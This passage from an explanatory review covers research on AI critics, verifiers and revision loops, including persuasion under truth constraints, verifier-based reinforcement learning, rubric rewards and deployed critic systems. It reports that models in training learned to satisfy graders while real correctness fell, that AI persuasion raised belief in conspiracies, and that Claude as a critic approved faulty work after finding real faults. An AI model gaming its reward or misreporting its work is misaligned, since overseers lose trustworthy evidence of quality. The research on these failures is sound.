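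*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) uses a loop driven by a model judge's scores to write and refine replies to political narratives, such as claims that NATO broke its promises. Human evaluators could tell the refined replies from the unrefined ones but could not separate replies of similar quality. Their comparisons don't show whether any of the replies would change a reader's mind.

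A proper test would randomly assign people to read a first draft, a draft revised after several rounds of criticism, or a draft chosen by best-of-n sampling with the same compute as the revisions. By the formula above, detecting a two-point difference would take about 5,000 readers in total. The experiments on political persuasion had roughly 15 times as many participants, so a sample of this size is feasible.

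### Adding a factual check

The simplest way to keep a persuasive writer honest is to tell it to use only true claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured what this does to people's beliefs. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued either for or against it. These are the average changes in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100:

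| Instruction to GPT-4o | Arguing for the conspiracy | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Persuade, using only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The instruction reduced the share of clearly false claims in the arguments for conspiracies from 22.8% to 5.9%. It also removed about three fifths of those arguments' effect, but little of the effect of the arguments against conspiracies. The two rows come from separately recruited groups, so the comparison between them is not randomised, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one in the first column.

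In the political experiments, by contrast, false claims seemed to add no persuasive power. The topics probably explain the difference. Most policies have some true evidence in their favour, while an automatic fact-check rated 91% of the participants' conspiracy theories as false. If so, accuracy reduces a writer's persuasiveness less when the honest case is stronger. Riverside Kitchen does need an oven, so its email should lose little persuasiveness by being accurate.

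An instruction may be enough for a writer that is not being trained to persuade. The results with simulated audiences suggest that the instruction becomes less effective once training rewards persuasion, so the check then has to be separate from the writer and affect which text is selected. One option is a penalty like the one in the Old Bailey experiment. Another is to discard every candidate that contains an unsupported claim and select from the rest by persuasion score.

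Discarding drafts that fail the check should remove fairly little of the gain from selecting the best one. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 12 drafts scores on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of six scores 1.27 above it. If half of the 12 drafts fail, selection therefore keeps 78% of its gain, or less if the false drafts tend to score higher. None of these studies tested such a filter on people.

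The check also needs careful design, because Wei and colleagues found that a model could not reliably spot fabrications when simply asked to look for them. Their auditor first lists the evidence items the argument uses, then lists every specific new fact, such as a named person, object, date or number, that matches none of them. Applied to the fundraising email, this should catch both Monday and the sixty people. The procedure works because the task contains a complete list of permitted facts. A political argument has no such list, so the checker must search for sources and will make mistakes.

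Relying on the audience to catch false claims is unlikely to work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than elite debaters, and that the share of false claims had almost no correlation with listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up.

Even a perfect check of each claim would miss some misleading arguments, because an argument can mislead by what it leaves out. When instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, although about 94% of its claims were not clearly false.

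## Training runs that use verifiers or critics as the reward

In a revision loop, feedback improves only the current draft. Training uses the same feedback to change the model's weights so that its first drafts improve. The verifier or critic then doesn't have to run each time the model writes, but any mistakes the verifier or critic made during training can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

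### From pass or fail to new weights

The usual way to train against a verifier is *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, trace the name to an open training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A training run repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
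2. The verifier compares each answer with an answer key, or runs each program on a set of tests, and gives it a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group.
4. It changes the weights so that answers like the above-average ones become more likely and answers like the below-average ones less likely.

Older methods often trained a critic of Barto's kind to predict the expected reward. The algorithm that DeepSeek-R1 used, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, takes the group's average instead. The *advantage* of answer $i$, which sets the direction and strength of the push it gets, is

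$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

Suppose a model adds up Riverside Kitchen's three gifts eight times and gets the right answer, 465, twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. If all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. The best problems for training are therefore those the model solves only some of the time.

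The reward contains no explanation, so the model has to learn from many problems what rewarded answers have in common. This works because generating and checking answers takes little compute.

Mathematics and code suited the method because they already had answer keys and test suites. Gupta and Joshi add that the reward needs no human labelling and that developers widely assumed it was hard to game. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B this way and raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0% to 55.0%.

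But the verifier isn't always the reason a model improves. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Models from other families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers attribute the gain to a detail of the training algorithm that strengthens habits the model already has. The question is unresolved, and it affects much of the field. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

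### Right answers rejected, wrong answers passed

A program that checks answers against a key has to recognise the same answer in different forms, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested three widely used checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and about 22% on a harder dataset. The checkers rejected correct answers more often as the models got better, because harder problems tend to have answers that a fixed set of rules can't match.

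In the example with eight answers, suppose the checker rejects one of the two correct ones. The accepted answer's advantage rises to 2.65, and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the wrong answers. Training then discourages a correct answer, as *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out. Huang, Zeng and colleagues reduced the problem by having a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected. Average accuracy after training rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took about 26% longer.

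A checker's settings can greatly change how many correct answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi audited four configurations of common mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all equivalent to the original. *Where the Verifier Fails* also found that one checker accepted wrong answers because its rounding tolerance grew with the size of the number. Once the number reached 10,000, the checker accepted any answer that was off by one, so it would reject 464 in place of 465 but accept £10,464 in place of £10,465.

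Test suites for code more often pass wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on a suite with such gaps to training on a repaired one. Both groups of models improved. The flawed suite had only a limited effect on results for new problems, and the reward given to wrong programs did not grow during training. In their summary of the evidence on leaky tests, Gupta and Joshi report that the gaps added 8.37 points to the training reward but changed results on new problems by 0.20 points, so the training reward overstated the models' progress.

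Given how badly a 10% false acceptance rate damages a filter on hard tasks, this may look surprising. A filter hands each wrongly accepted draft to the user. Training only needs right answers to earn more than wrong ones on average. If $\alpha$ is the false acceptance rate and $\rho$ is the share of right answers that the verifier rejects, a right answer earns $1-\rho$ on average and a wrong one earns $\alpha$. The difference is

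$$J = 1 - \rho - \alpha.$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random verifier errors. As long as $J$ is positive, they mainly slow learning. At $J=0$ the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. In the experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best score on unit tests only from 0.892 to 0.869. With both at 50%, where $J$ is zero, the best score was 0.781. Most of these figures come from a single run, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

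The tolerance for random errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5 7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30%.

Systematic verifier errors are far more dangerous than random ones, because models in training learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model verifier and made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. When they used it as the reward in training, the rewards it gave rose late in the run while the share of answers that were actually correct fell. A verifier's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its reliability during training.

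For most checks on prose, a failure reliably shows that the text is flawed, but a pass doesn't reliably show that it is good. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) presents a training method for such checks. They can train a model to avoid writing broken emails, but it needs another training signal to learn to write good ones.

### Rewards for work without an answer key

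*Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, was an early attempt to train on a model's own criticism. They started with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. The model answered, criticised its answer using a written principle, and revised it. After several rounds with different principles, the researchers trained a model on the final revisions. The critiques helped produce the training data, so no critic was needed afterwards. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices.

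The revisions scored as less harmful, and most of the change came in the first round. But the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they revised without one. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the principle and the second attempt, much as it did in several of the writing loops.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, kept the four steps of training with a verifier and replaced the answer key with a rubric written for each prompt. A model judge decides which items an answer meets. In the simplest version the reward is the weighted share,

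$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if the answer meets item $j$ and $w_j$ is the item's weight. If the charity's rubric gave 3 points for the right total, 2 for explaining what the money buys and 1 for warmth, a cold but accurate and informative email would earn 5/6, or 0.83.

A rubric reward can fail because the judge misreads an item or because the rubric describes quality poorly. Gupta and Joshi report evidence of both problems. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited items that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, the share showed no such trend, but other model judges that compared the answers without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. Training had apparently improved the model's rubric scores while making its answers worse. Rubrics written without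 a reference answer also led to a lower score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, than rubrics based on one (32.0 compared with 35.9).

Mathematical proofs are an intermediate case. A proof is either valid or invalid, but it has no final number to compare with an answer key, and a proof checker can't process ordinary prose directly. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025), DeepSeek trained a grader on proofs that experts had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader had to list each proof's faults and was rewarded for predicting the expert's score. It could get that reward even if it invented the faults, so another model checked whether they were real.

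The grader then supplied the reward for the model that wrote the proofs. Part of the model's reward also depended on how accurately it assessed its own proof, which encouraged it to admit gaps or, better, to repair them first. As the model improved, its proofs became harder to grade, so DeepSeek ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the combined results to train the grader further. With extensive computation spent on checking and revising, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. DeepSeek calls the grader a verifier, but by the definitions used here it is a critic, since it can pass a faulty proof. It learned from expert scores for something that has a right answer, and nobody has a comparable set of expert scores for warmth.

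### What should a critic be rewarded for?

Training a critic requires a measure of good criticism, and the obvious one is whether the writer's next answer is better. Xi, Huang and colleagues (*Critique-RL*, 2025) tried this on mathematics problems and used an answer key to score the writer's answers before and after revision. They trained the critic and kept the writer fixed.

When the critic was rewarded for the final result, it learned to leave answers alone, so it preserved right answers but repaired few wrong ones. A much larger reward for repairing a wrong answer than for preserving a right one led it to repair more answers but also spoil more. In the repair-and-spoil formula, each reward improved only one of $c$ and $b$. Neither made the critic much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

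Xi and colleagues trained their critic in two stages. In the first, they rewarded it only for judging the draft correctly. In the second, they also rewarded it when the revised answer was right. With Qwen2.5 7B as both writer and critic, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 45.7% without a critic and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. A critic trained by imitation alone gave 51.8%, and one rewarded only when the revised answer was right gave 53.9%. The two-stage critic's verdicts were right 85% of the time.

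This study also compared critique and revision with extra sampling, a comparison many other studies omit. Training the writer directly, with no critic, gave 49.8%, and a majority vote over 12 of that writer's answers gave 56.8%. One draft, one critique and one revision scored higher than the majority vote.

That result would be more impressive if the writer had been stronger. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested the same base model on MATH-500, which is drawn from the same benchmark. It scored 64.6% before any training and 80.0% after training with a verifier. Different prompts and settings can explain some of the gap, but direct training can evidently achieve much more than it did in that comparison. The critic also helped strong writers much less, raising Qwen2.5 72B from 79.1% to 80.3% and a reasoning model from 84.6% to 86.6%.

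For tasks without an answer key, a judge has to decide whether the revision is better. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, had the writer produce five revisions from each critique. A model judge compared each revision with the draft twice, once in each order, and the critique's reward was the share of those ten comparisons that the revisions won. For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained a second critic on a judge's preferences between critiques.

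People then compared revisions of 200 responses. They preferred the revisions based on the first critic's critiques 47.5% of the time and those based on the second's 27.0% of the time, and the rest were ties. When they compared the critiques instead, they preferred the first critic's by a smaller margin, 38.0% to 29.5%. People also preferred the second critic's critiques to those of two untrained models, but the resulting revisions were about equally good. The second critic's critiques tended to be full of analysis but vague about what to change.

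### TAISCORE

The most detailed study of this problem in open-ended writing is *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tested whether larger critics give more useful advice, using 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a writing benchmark scored by a model. They replaced a smaller critic with a larger one while keeping the draft and the writer the same, then replaced a smaller writer with a larger one while keeping the draft and the critique the same. A model judge rated how good the critique looked and how closely the revision followed it, both on a 10-point scale.

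Larger critics wrote better-looking critiques in all five comparisons, but revisions based on them improved the draft by only 0.09 points more on average. Larger writers given the same critique improved the draft by 0.39 points more on average and followed the advice much more closely. The difference remains even for the same increase in size, since going from 8B to 32B parameters added 0.09 points for the critic and 0.31 for the writer.

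One martial-arts story shows how good advice can fail when the writer doesn't fully carry it out. An 8B critic suggested a former rival and a stronger mentor, and the 8B writer added both. A 32B critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. The judge rated the 32B critique higher, 9.00 against 8.33, but the writer used only isolated pieces of it and scored 3.50 for following the advice, compared with 8.75 for the 8B critique. Kim and colleagues picked this case to illustrate the point, so it isn't typical.

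The smaller model wrote each draft, so a larger model might well have improved it with no critique at all. The larger writers' closer match with the advice suggests that the critique contributed to their advantage, but the comparison can't show how much.

Kim and colleagues concluded that a critic should be trained for the writer that will use its advice. Their reward, TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), comes from gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model receives the task, draft, critique and revision together and gives a single score from 1 to 10. The score depends on whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the writer acted on it, whether that aspect of the text improved, and whether everything still fits the task. A critique gets a low score if the text improved for an unrelated reason.

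The training again uses group comparison. The critic writes four critiques of one draft, and the writer revises the draft once using each critique. Training then updates the critic's weights to make the critiques with above-average scores more likely. Since the draft and the writer are the same for all four, most of the difference in score should come from the critiques.

Before training the writer, the researchers measured how much one revision raised the WritingBench score under different kinds of feedback. The drafts averaged 72.33.

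| Feedback to the 8B writer | Gain from one revision |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's comments on a different text | +0.55 |
| Untrained 120B critic | +1.49 |
| 8B critic rewarded for good-looking critiques | +1.90 |
| 8B critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| 8B critic rewarded with TAISCORE | +2.78 |

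The third row is a good control because its comments came from the same critic and had the same style, but were written about another text. They helped less than no comments at all, so most of the trained critic's gain came from the specific content of its advice. The 120B critic added only about half a point to what the writer achieved by simply trying again.

The next step was to train the writer itself. Whenever a judge that couldn't see the critique preferred the revision to the draft, the two became a training pair. Direct preference optimisation then made the writer more likely to produce texts like the revision and less likely to produce texts like the draft. In the full version, training alternated between the critic and the writer for three rounds, so that the critic could adapt to the writer's remaining faults.

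After this training, the writer scored 75.41 on WritingBench with pairs from the untrained 120B critic, 75.96 with pairs from the TAISCORE critic, and 76.72 when the critic and writer trained in turns. The highest score is 4.4 points above the starting score, and training with the untrained critic's pairs produced about 70% of that gain. The comparison doesn't include a writer trained on revisions made without any critique, or on the best of several fresh drafts, so some of the roughly three points gained with the untrained critic may not come from its critiques. Scores varied by around 0.1 points between sets of outputs, but this doesn't include variation between training runs, which could matter when two critics differ by half a point.

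A critic trained for one writer was less useful to another. Trained on pairs from a critic tailored to a 3B Llama model, the same 8B writer scored 74.62, below its score with the untrained 120B critic. This supports the argument for matching the critic to the writer, but it also means that replacing the writer may require retraining the critic.

Model judges supplied both the reward and the evaluation. Kim and colleagues checked the reward by having Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions using the reward judge's instructions. For 89.5% of prompts, the two judges shared at least one top choice among the four revisions, although ties make this overlap more likely. They agreed on 77.9% of the pairs that neither had scored as equal. Both judges could still favor revisions that readers would not.

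There was also a small test with people. Three students compared responses to 50 of the benchmark's prompts without knowing which system had written them, and the majority decided:

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Tie | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAISCORE writer and original writer | 42 | 5 | 3 |
| TAISCORE writer and writer trained with the 120B critic | 35 | 7 | 7 |
| Writer trained in turns with its critic and TAISCORE writer | 36 | 8 | 5 |

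The students agreed quite strongly with the model judges about the order. Even where WritingBench scores differed by less than a point, the higher scorer won at least five times as many prompts as it lost, counting only prompts with a clear winner. This is much better evidence than most training studies on open-ended writing offer, but three students are a narrow audience. They also judged which response fulfilled the instruction better, not whether a story moved them or an appeal persuaded them to donate.

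### Critics that fall behind

A critic can also lose its usefulness as the model it critiques learns. Early in training the model makes crude mistakes, and later it makes subtle ones that need different advice. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, studied this with agents in four simulated environments, including an online shop and a science laboratory, each with an official scoring program. Their system, ECHO, trains the agent and its critic together. Given an attempt and its official score, the critic writes eight critiques, and the agent tries again once with each.

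The critic's reward depends on how much the score $s$ rises, with extra credit near the top of the scale:

$$r = \ln\frac{1 - s_{\text{before}} + 0.1}{1 - s_{\text{after}} + 0.1}.$$

An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 receives a reward of 0.05, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 receives 0.29. Without the extra reward, training would do little to reinforce a critic for finding the last small fault in a nearly perfect attempt.

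These are the final scores for Qwen3 4B:

| Environment | Training without a critic | With a frozen critic | With a critic that also trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science laboratory | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Search questions | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

The frozen critic hurt performance in two of the four environments, and on average it did slightly worse than training with no critic. Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its advice going out of date. In the shop, the frozen critic did well at first and fell behind later, which fits that explanation. But it seems to have had no training, so elsewhere it may have been a poor critic from the start.

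To test whether the critiques did more than give the agent another chance, the researchers compared eight attempts guided by critiques with eight fresh attempts made without them. In the shop, late in training, the guided attempts scored on average 7.5 points higher than the original attempt, and the fresh attempts scored 0.2 points higher. In the laboratory, the gains were 3.8 points with critiques and 0.3 without.

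The two conditions had the same budget for attempts, but the comparison favored the guided attempts. The average of eight fresh attempts should be about as good as the first attempt, so their expected gain is near zero. A fair test would compare the guided attempts with the best of the eight fresh ones, chosen by the official score that the critic had access to.

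## Evidence from systems in use

Companies and conferences already use model critics on real work, but seldom with a control group. The best exception is a trial at a scientific conference, where a model critiqued texts written by people.

### A randomised trial on peer reviews

Authors at machine learning conferences often complain of reviews that call their work "not novel" without saying why. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested whether comments from a model would lead reviewers to improve such reviews. They ran the trial at ICLR 2025, which had more than 11,000 submissions and about four reviews for each. A model was the critic, and the writer was a human reviewer who could ignore its comments. Each review went through only one round of feedback.

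Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly split the papers into three equal groups. No reviews would receive feedback in the first group, a random half of each paper's reviews would in the second, and all reviews would in the third. This assigned 22,467 reviews to receive feedback and 22,364 to the control group. An hour after a reviewer submitted a review assigned to receive feedback, the system posted its comments, which only that reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see.

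The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5 each drafted comments, and a third merged them. A fourth call removed comments that were wrong, unclear or petty, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format.

The feedback then had to pass four tests, which models also ran. It had to make constructive suggestions, address the reviewer, do more than restate the review, and have the right format. Only the format has a fixed right answer, so most of this screening was subjective. If the feedback failed any test, the whole process ran once more. If it failed again, the system posted nothing, which happened for 829 reviews. The system classified another 2,692 as needing no comments, which left 18,946 reviews with feedback.

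None of the four tests checked whether a comment was true. The main safeguard against false comments was a requirement that the system be certain and quote the paper before telling a reviewer that they had misread it, so it rarely made such comments. CriticGPT had faced the same trade-off between missing problems and inventing them.

| Outcome | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who revised their review | 9.4% | 26.6% of those who received comments |
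| Average change in length of the review | +7 words | +21 words |
| Average length of the authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's answer to that reply | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% (difference not significant) |

The first row slightly overstates the effect of the feedback, because the 26.6% excludes reviews that were already good enough, while the control group includes such reviews. Even if no one in the feedback group revised without receiving comments, the revision rate for the whole group would be 22.4%, so the comments raised the rate by at least 13 percentage points. At about 50 cents per review, each additional revision cost less than $4.

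Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. But these 100 came only from reviewers who had received three or four comments and acted on more than 60% of them. Most reviewers acted on a much smaller share. By a model's count, reviewers acted on about 18% of all the comments the system posted.

Reviewers who revised after feedback also lengthened their reviews by an average of 80 words. Thakkar and colleagues cite research in which length strongly biased people's judgments of review quality, so part of the 89% may reflect a preference for longer reviews. No one compared the control group's revisions with their originals, and reviewers who revised without feedback may have improved their reviews too.

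Some revisions consisted largely of the critic's words. One reviewer had complained that a paper considered no visual tasks other than image classification. The feedback included two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. Another reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama. After feedback that the paper had results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. The second comment supplied a fact the reviewer had missed, which is probably more useful than better phrasing.

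The feedback had no significant effect on the average change in reviewers' scores or on acceptance rates. This is weak evidence against the feedback, because the system was meant to make reviews clearer and more specific, and a conference can choose better papers while accepting the same share of them. The trial did not measure the quality of those choices. Authors wrote 6% longer replies when their reviewer was in the feedback group, perhaps because a specific criticism gives them more to answer.

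### A critic for web pages

In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of a system in which models wrote both the drafts and the criticism. The system began as a way to get better-looking web pages from Claude, whose designs usually worked but looked bland. When Claude judged its own pages, it praised them even when a person would have found them mediocre. A separate critic was lenient too, but the engineer found it much easier to make that critic sceptical than to make the writer critical of its own work.

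The critic scored each page on four criteria:

- **Design quality:** whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
- **Originality:** whether the page shows deliberate choices or looks like a template.
- **Craft:** whether basics such as spacing and contrast are right.
- **Functionality:** whether users can find what they need and complete their tasks.

The first two counted for more, because Claude already did well on the others. The engineer showed the critic examples with detailed scores so that its judgement would match the engineer's. The critic opened each page in a browser, used it, took screenshots, and wrote its scores and comments. The loop ran for 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. After each round the writer could refine its design or start again in another style.

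The critic's scores mostly rose and then levelled off, much as repeated refinement produced smaller and smaller gains in the writing experiments. Later pages tended to be better, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last one. Saving every version is therefore sensible, although someone still has to choose among them.

Stopping early could also have prevented a late change of direction. In one run, the writer was building a website for a Dutch art museum, and by the ninth round it had a polished but predictable dark page. In the tenth it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional gallery, with pictures on the walls and doorways between rooms. The engineer hadn't seen anything like it come from a single attempt. A rule that ended the loop when changes became small, or one that rejected risky revisions, might have stopped at round nine.

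The first version in each run, written before any critic had commented, was already noticeably better than a page Claude made without special instructions. The writer's prompt already contained the four criteria. On RefineBench, too, a large part of the apparent benefit of feedback came from telling the writer the standard. A fair test of the critic would therefore give the writer the criteria from the start and measure only the improvement over its first version. The phrase "museum quality" in the prompt also made the pages look more alike.

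### Testing a program by using it

The engineer then applied the same idea to complete applications. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The writer built one feature at a time, after agreeing with the critic on the criteria for a finished feature. For the level editor of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria. The critic then clicked through the running application as a user would, and tested its database and the parts that exchange data. It sent the work back if any criterion scored below the threshold.

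Like other critics with tools, this one still relies on judgement. It gets facts from the browser but has to decide what to click and whether a fault matters. At first Claude did this badly. It found real faults, talked itself into treating them as minor, and approved the work. The engineer read Claude's logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions several times. Even then, Claude missed some bugs in features it hadn't tested thoroughly.

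For comparison, a single agent received the same one-sentence request for the game-making program. Its program looked reasonable, but the game didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced a game the engineer could play, with some faults in the physics, and cost over 20 times as much.

That comparison can't isolate the critic's contribution. The full system also had the planner, which expanded the request to 16 features, and a set of design guidelines. It was also one run against one run, and the baseline used a twentieth of the money. For the same cost, a developer could have run the single agent about 20 times. If each run had an independent 10% chance of producing a playable game, at least one of the 20 would work with probability

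$$1 - 0.9^{20} = 0.88.$$

The 10% is only an illustration, and the single agent attempted fewer features. Someone would also have to play the games to find the one that worked, though a critic that can use the application could do this without sending any feedback.

When a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out, the engineer simplified the system by removing one component at a time and looking at the result. The writer no longer needed the work divided into small pieces, so the critic moved from checking every feature to checking the whole application at the end. For tasks that the new model could handle reliably alone, the critic added cost without much benefit. It remained useful on harder ones. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the critic found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.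 (It was less help with the music, because Claude can't hear.)

This is consistent with revision repairing some drafts and spoiling others, since a better first draft leaves less to repair. Models have improved a good deal since Opus 4.6, so such a critic is probably now needed for fewer tasks or for harder ones.

One developer's report can establish that something is possible and describe how it fails. It is good evidence that a critic can find a record button that doesn't work, because anyone can press the button. It is much weaker evidence that the pages became more beautiful, because the same person wrote the criteria, trained the critic's taste on examples, and judged the results knowing how they were produced. The report also comes from the company that sells the model. The observations that count against the loop, that middle versions were often better and that some tasks no longer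 needed the critic, deserve more weight because an engineer with an interest in the system had little to gain from reporting them.

### When to add a critic

The company had given more general advice in 2024. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide based on work with dozens of teams, calls the writer-critic loop the "evaluator-optimizer" pattern. It recommends the loop where there are clear criteria for evaluation and where revision brings a measurable benefit. Two signs suggest that a task is suitable:

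1. The model's answer demonstrably improves when a person puts feedback into words.
2. A model can supply feedback of that kind.

Before building anything, a developer can check whether the writer model can use good advice, and then whether the critic model can give it. Riverside Kitchen could have a volunteer comment on a dozen draft emails and have the model revise them. If supporters like the revisions no better than the drafts, there is little point in automating the comments. If they do like them better, the charity can substitute a model's comments and see how much of the gain remains. The experiments on reasoning errors also tested these two abilities separately.

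The word "demonstrably" does not specify who must be convinced. A model's score might rise in both checks without any supporter noticing a difference. The guide's examples include literary translation, where a critic might notice nuances that the translator missed. Yet in the later experiment with novels, readers still tended to prefer professional translations to those that had passed such reviews.

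The guide advises developers to find the simplest solution that works and to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome. By that standard, whether the 20-fold cost is justified depends on how much a working application is worth and how often something cheaper would produce one. It may be justified for a program that a company will use for years, but probably not for a page for a single event. In the later account of the generator and critic, the engineer largely followed this advice, but only after building the full system and making a first attempt to cut many parts at once, which made it hard to tell which ones mattered.

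Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* lists the pattern among the three that the company sees most often in production. Its popularity doesn't show that it improves the output, because a team can keep a critic for years without ever testing the system without one.

### Tests and opinions in the same system

LLM-Modulo combined hard and soft critics for planning, and some commercial tools now do something similar for software. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes a critic that Google added to Jules, its coding agent. When Jules writes a change to a program, the critic reviews the code and its description before the user sees them. The critic reports faults but doesn't fix them. Jules revises the code, and the critic can review it again until it finds no more faults.

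Korevec and colleagues give three examples of faults that the critic should catch. Code can pass every test and still fail on inputs that the tests don't cover. A change can compile but silently drop a required field. Code can also give the right answer by a needlessly slow method. The exact checks pass in each case because nobody wrote one for that fault, but a model that understands the purpose of the code might catch it.

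The drawback is that the loop ends only when the critic has no more objections. A lenient critic would let faulty code through after one round, and a critic that invents faults could keep Jules revising code that was already right. The announcement doesn't report how often the critic misses or invents faults, or how much the final code improves. It still advises users to review the code carefully.

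Meta (2026) published numbers for a system that combines the two kinds of feedback. Its AI coding agents had trouble with a data-processing system of more than 4,100 files because much of what engineers knew about it was not written down. For example, two settings use different names for the same operation, and confusing them produces wrong output without an error message. Meta had more than 50 specialised agents read the code and write 59 short guides for other agents to use.

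Model critics reviewed the guides in three rounds, and other agents corrected them. The average quality score rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5. Meta checked all the file paths in the guides and found that none was invented. A few lines of code can check that a path exists, but not that the guide sends the agent to the right file. Because the code changes, automatic jobs repeat the path checks and the critics' reviews every few weeks.

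The rise of 0.55 points is hard to interpret because a model assigned the scores, and Meta doesn't report rescoring unchanged guides or asking engineers to compare the versions. In preliminary tests on six tasks, which come closer to measuring outcomes, agents with the guides used about 40% fewer tool calls and tokens than agents without them. But these tests compared the finished guides only with no guides, so they can't show whether the three rounds of criticism contributed anything. Testing that would have required agents with the first versions of the guides.

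Counting tool calls also measures effort rather than code quality. Meta originally complained that agents wrote code that compiled but was subtly wrong, and it gives no figures on how often that still happens. It mentions academic research in which AI-written guides of this kind made agents less successful on well-known open-source projects. Meta replies that models had already seen those projects in training but had not seen its private code. This is plausible, and comparing success rates on Meta's own tasks with and without the guides would test it.

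### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A proof checker can give a much stronger guarantee than a test suite or a critic. It is a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. The false acceptance rate in the earlier arithmetic is then practically zero, so even a writer that fails 99 times in 100 can safely keep trying.

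Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes such a loop applied to existing software. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, whereas proofs of this kind had historically taken experts years.

A proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and writing one is often the hard part. The project took its statements from *fuzz tests*, which many open-source libraries already had. These tests run a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. A proof covers every possible input up to a set size, including those a fuzz test never tries.

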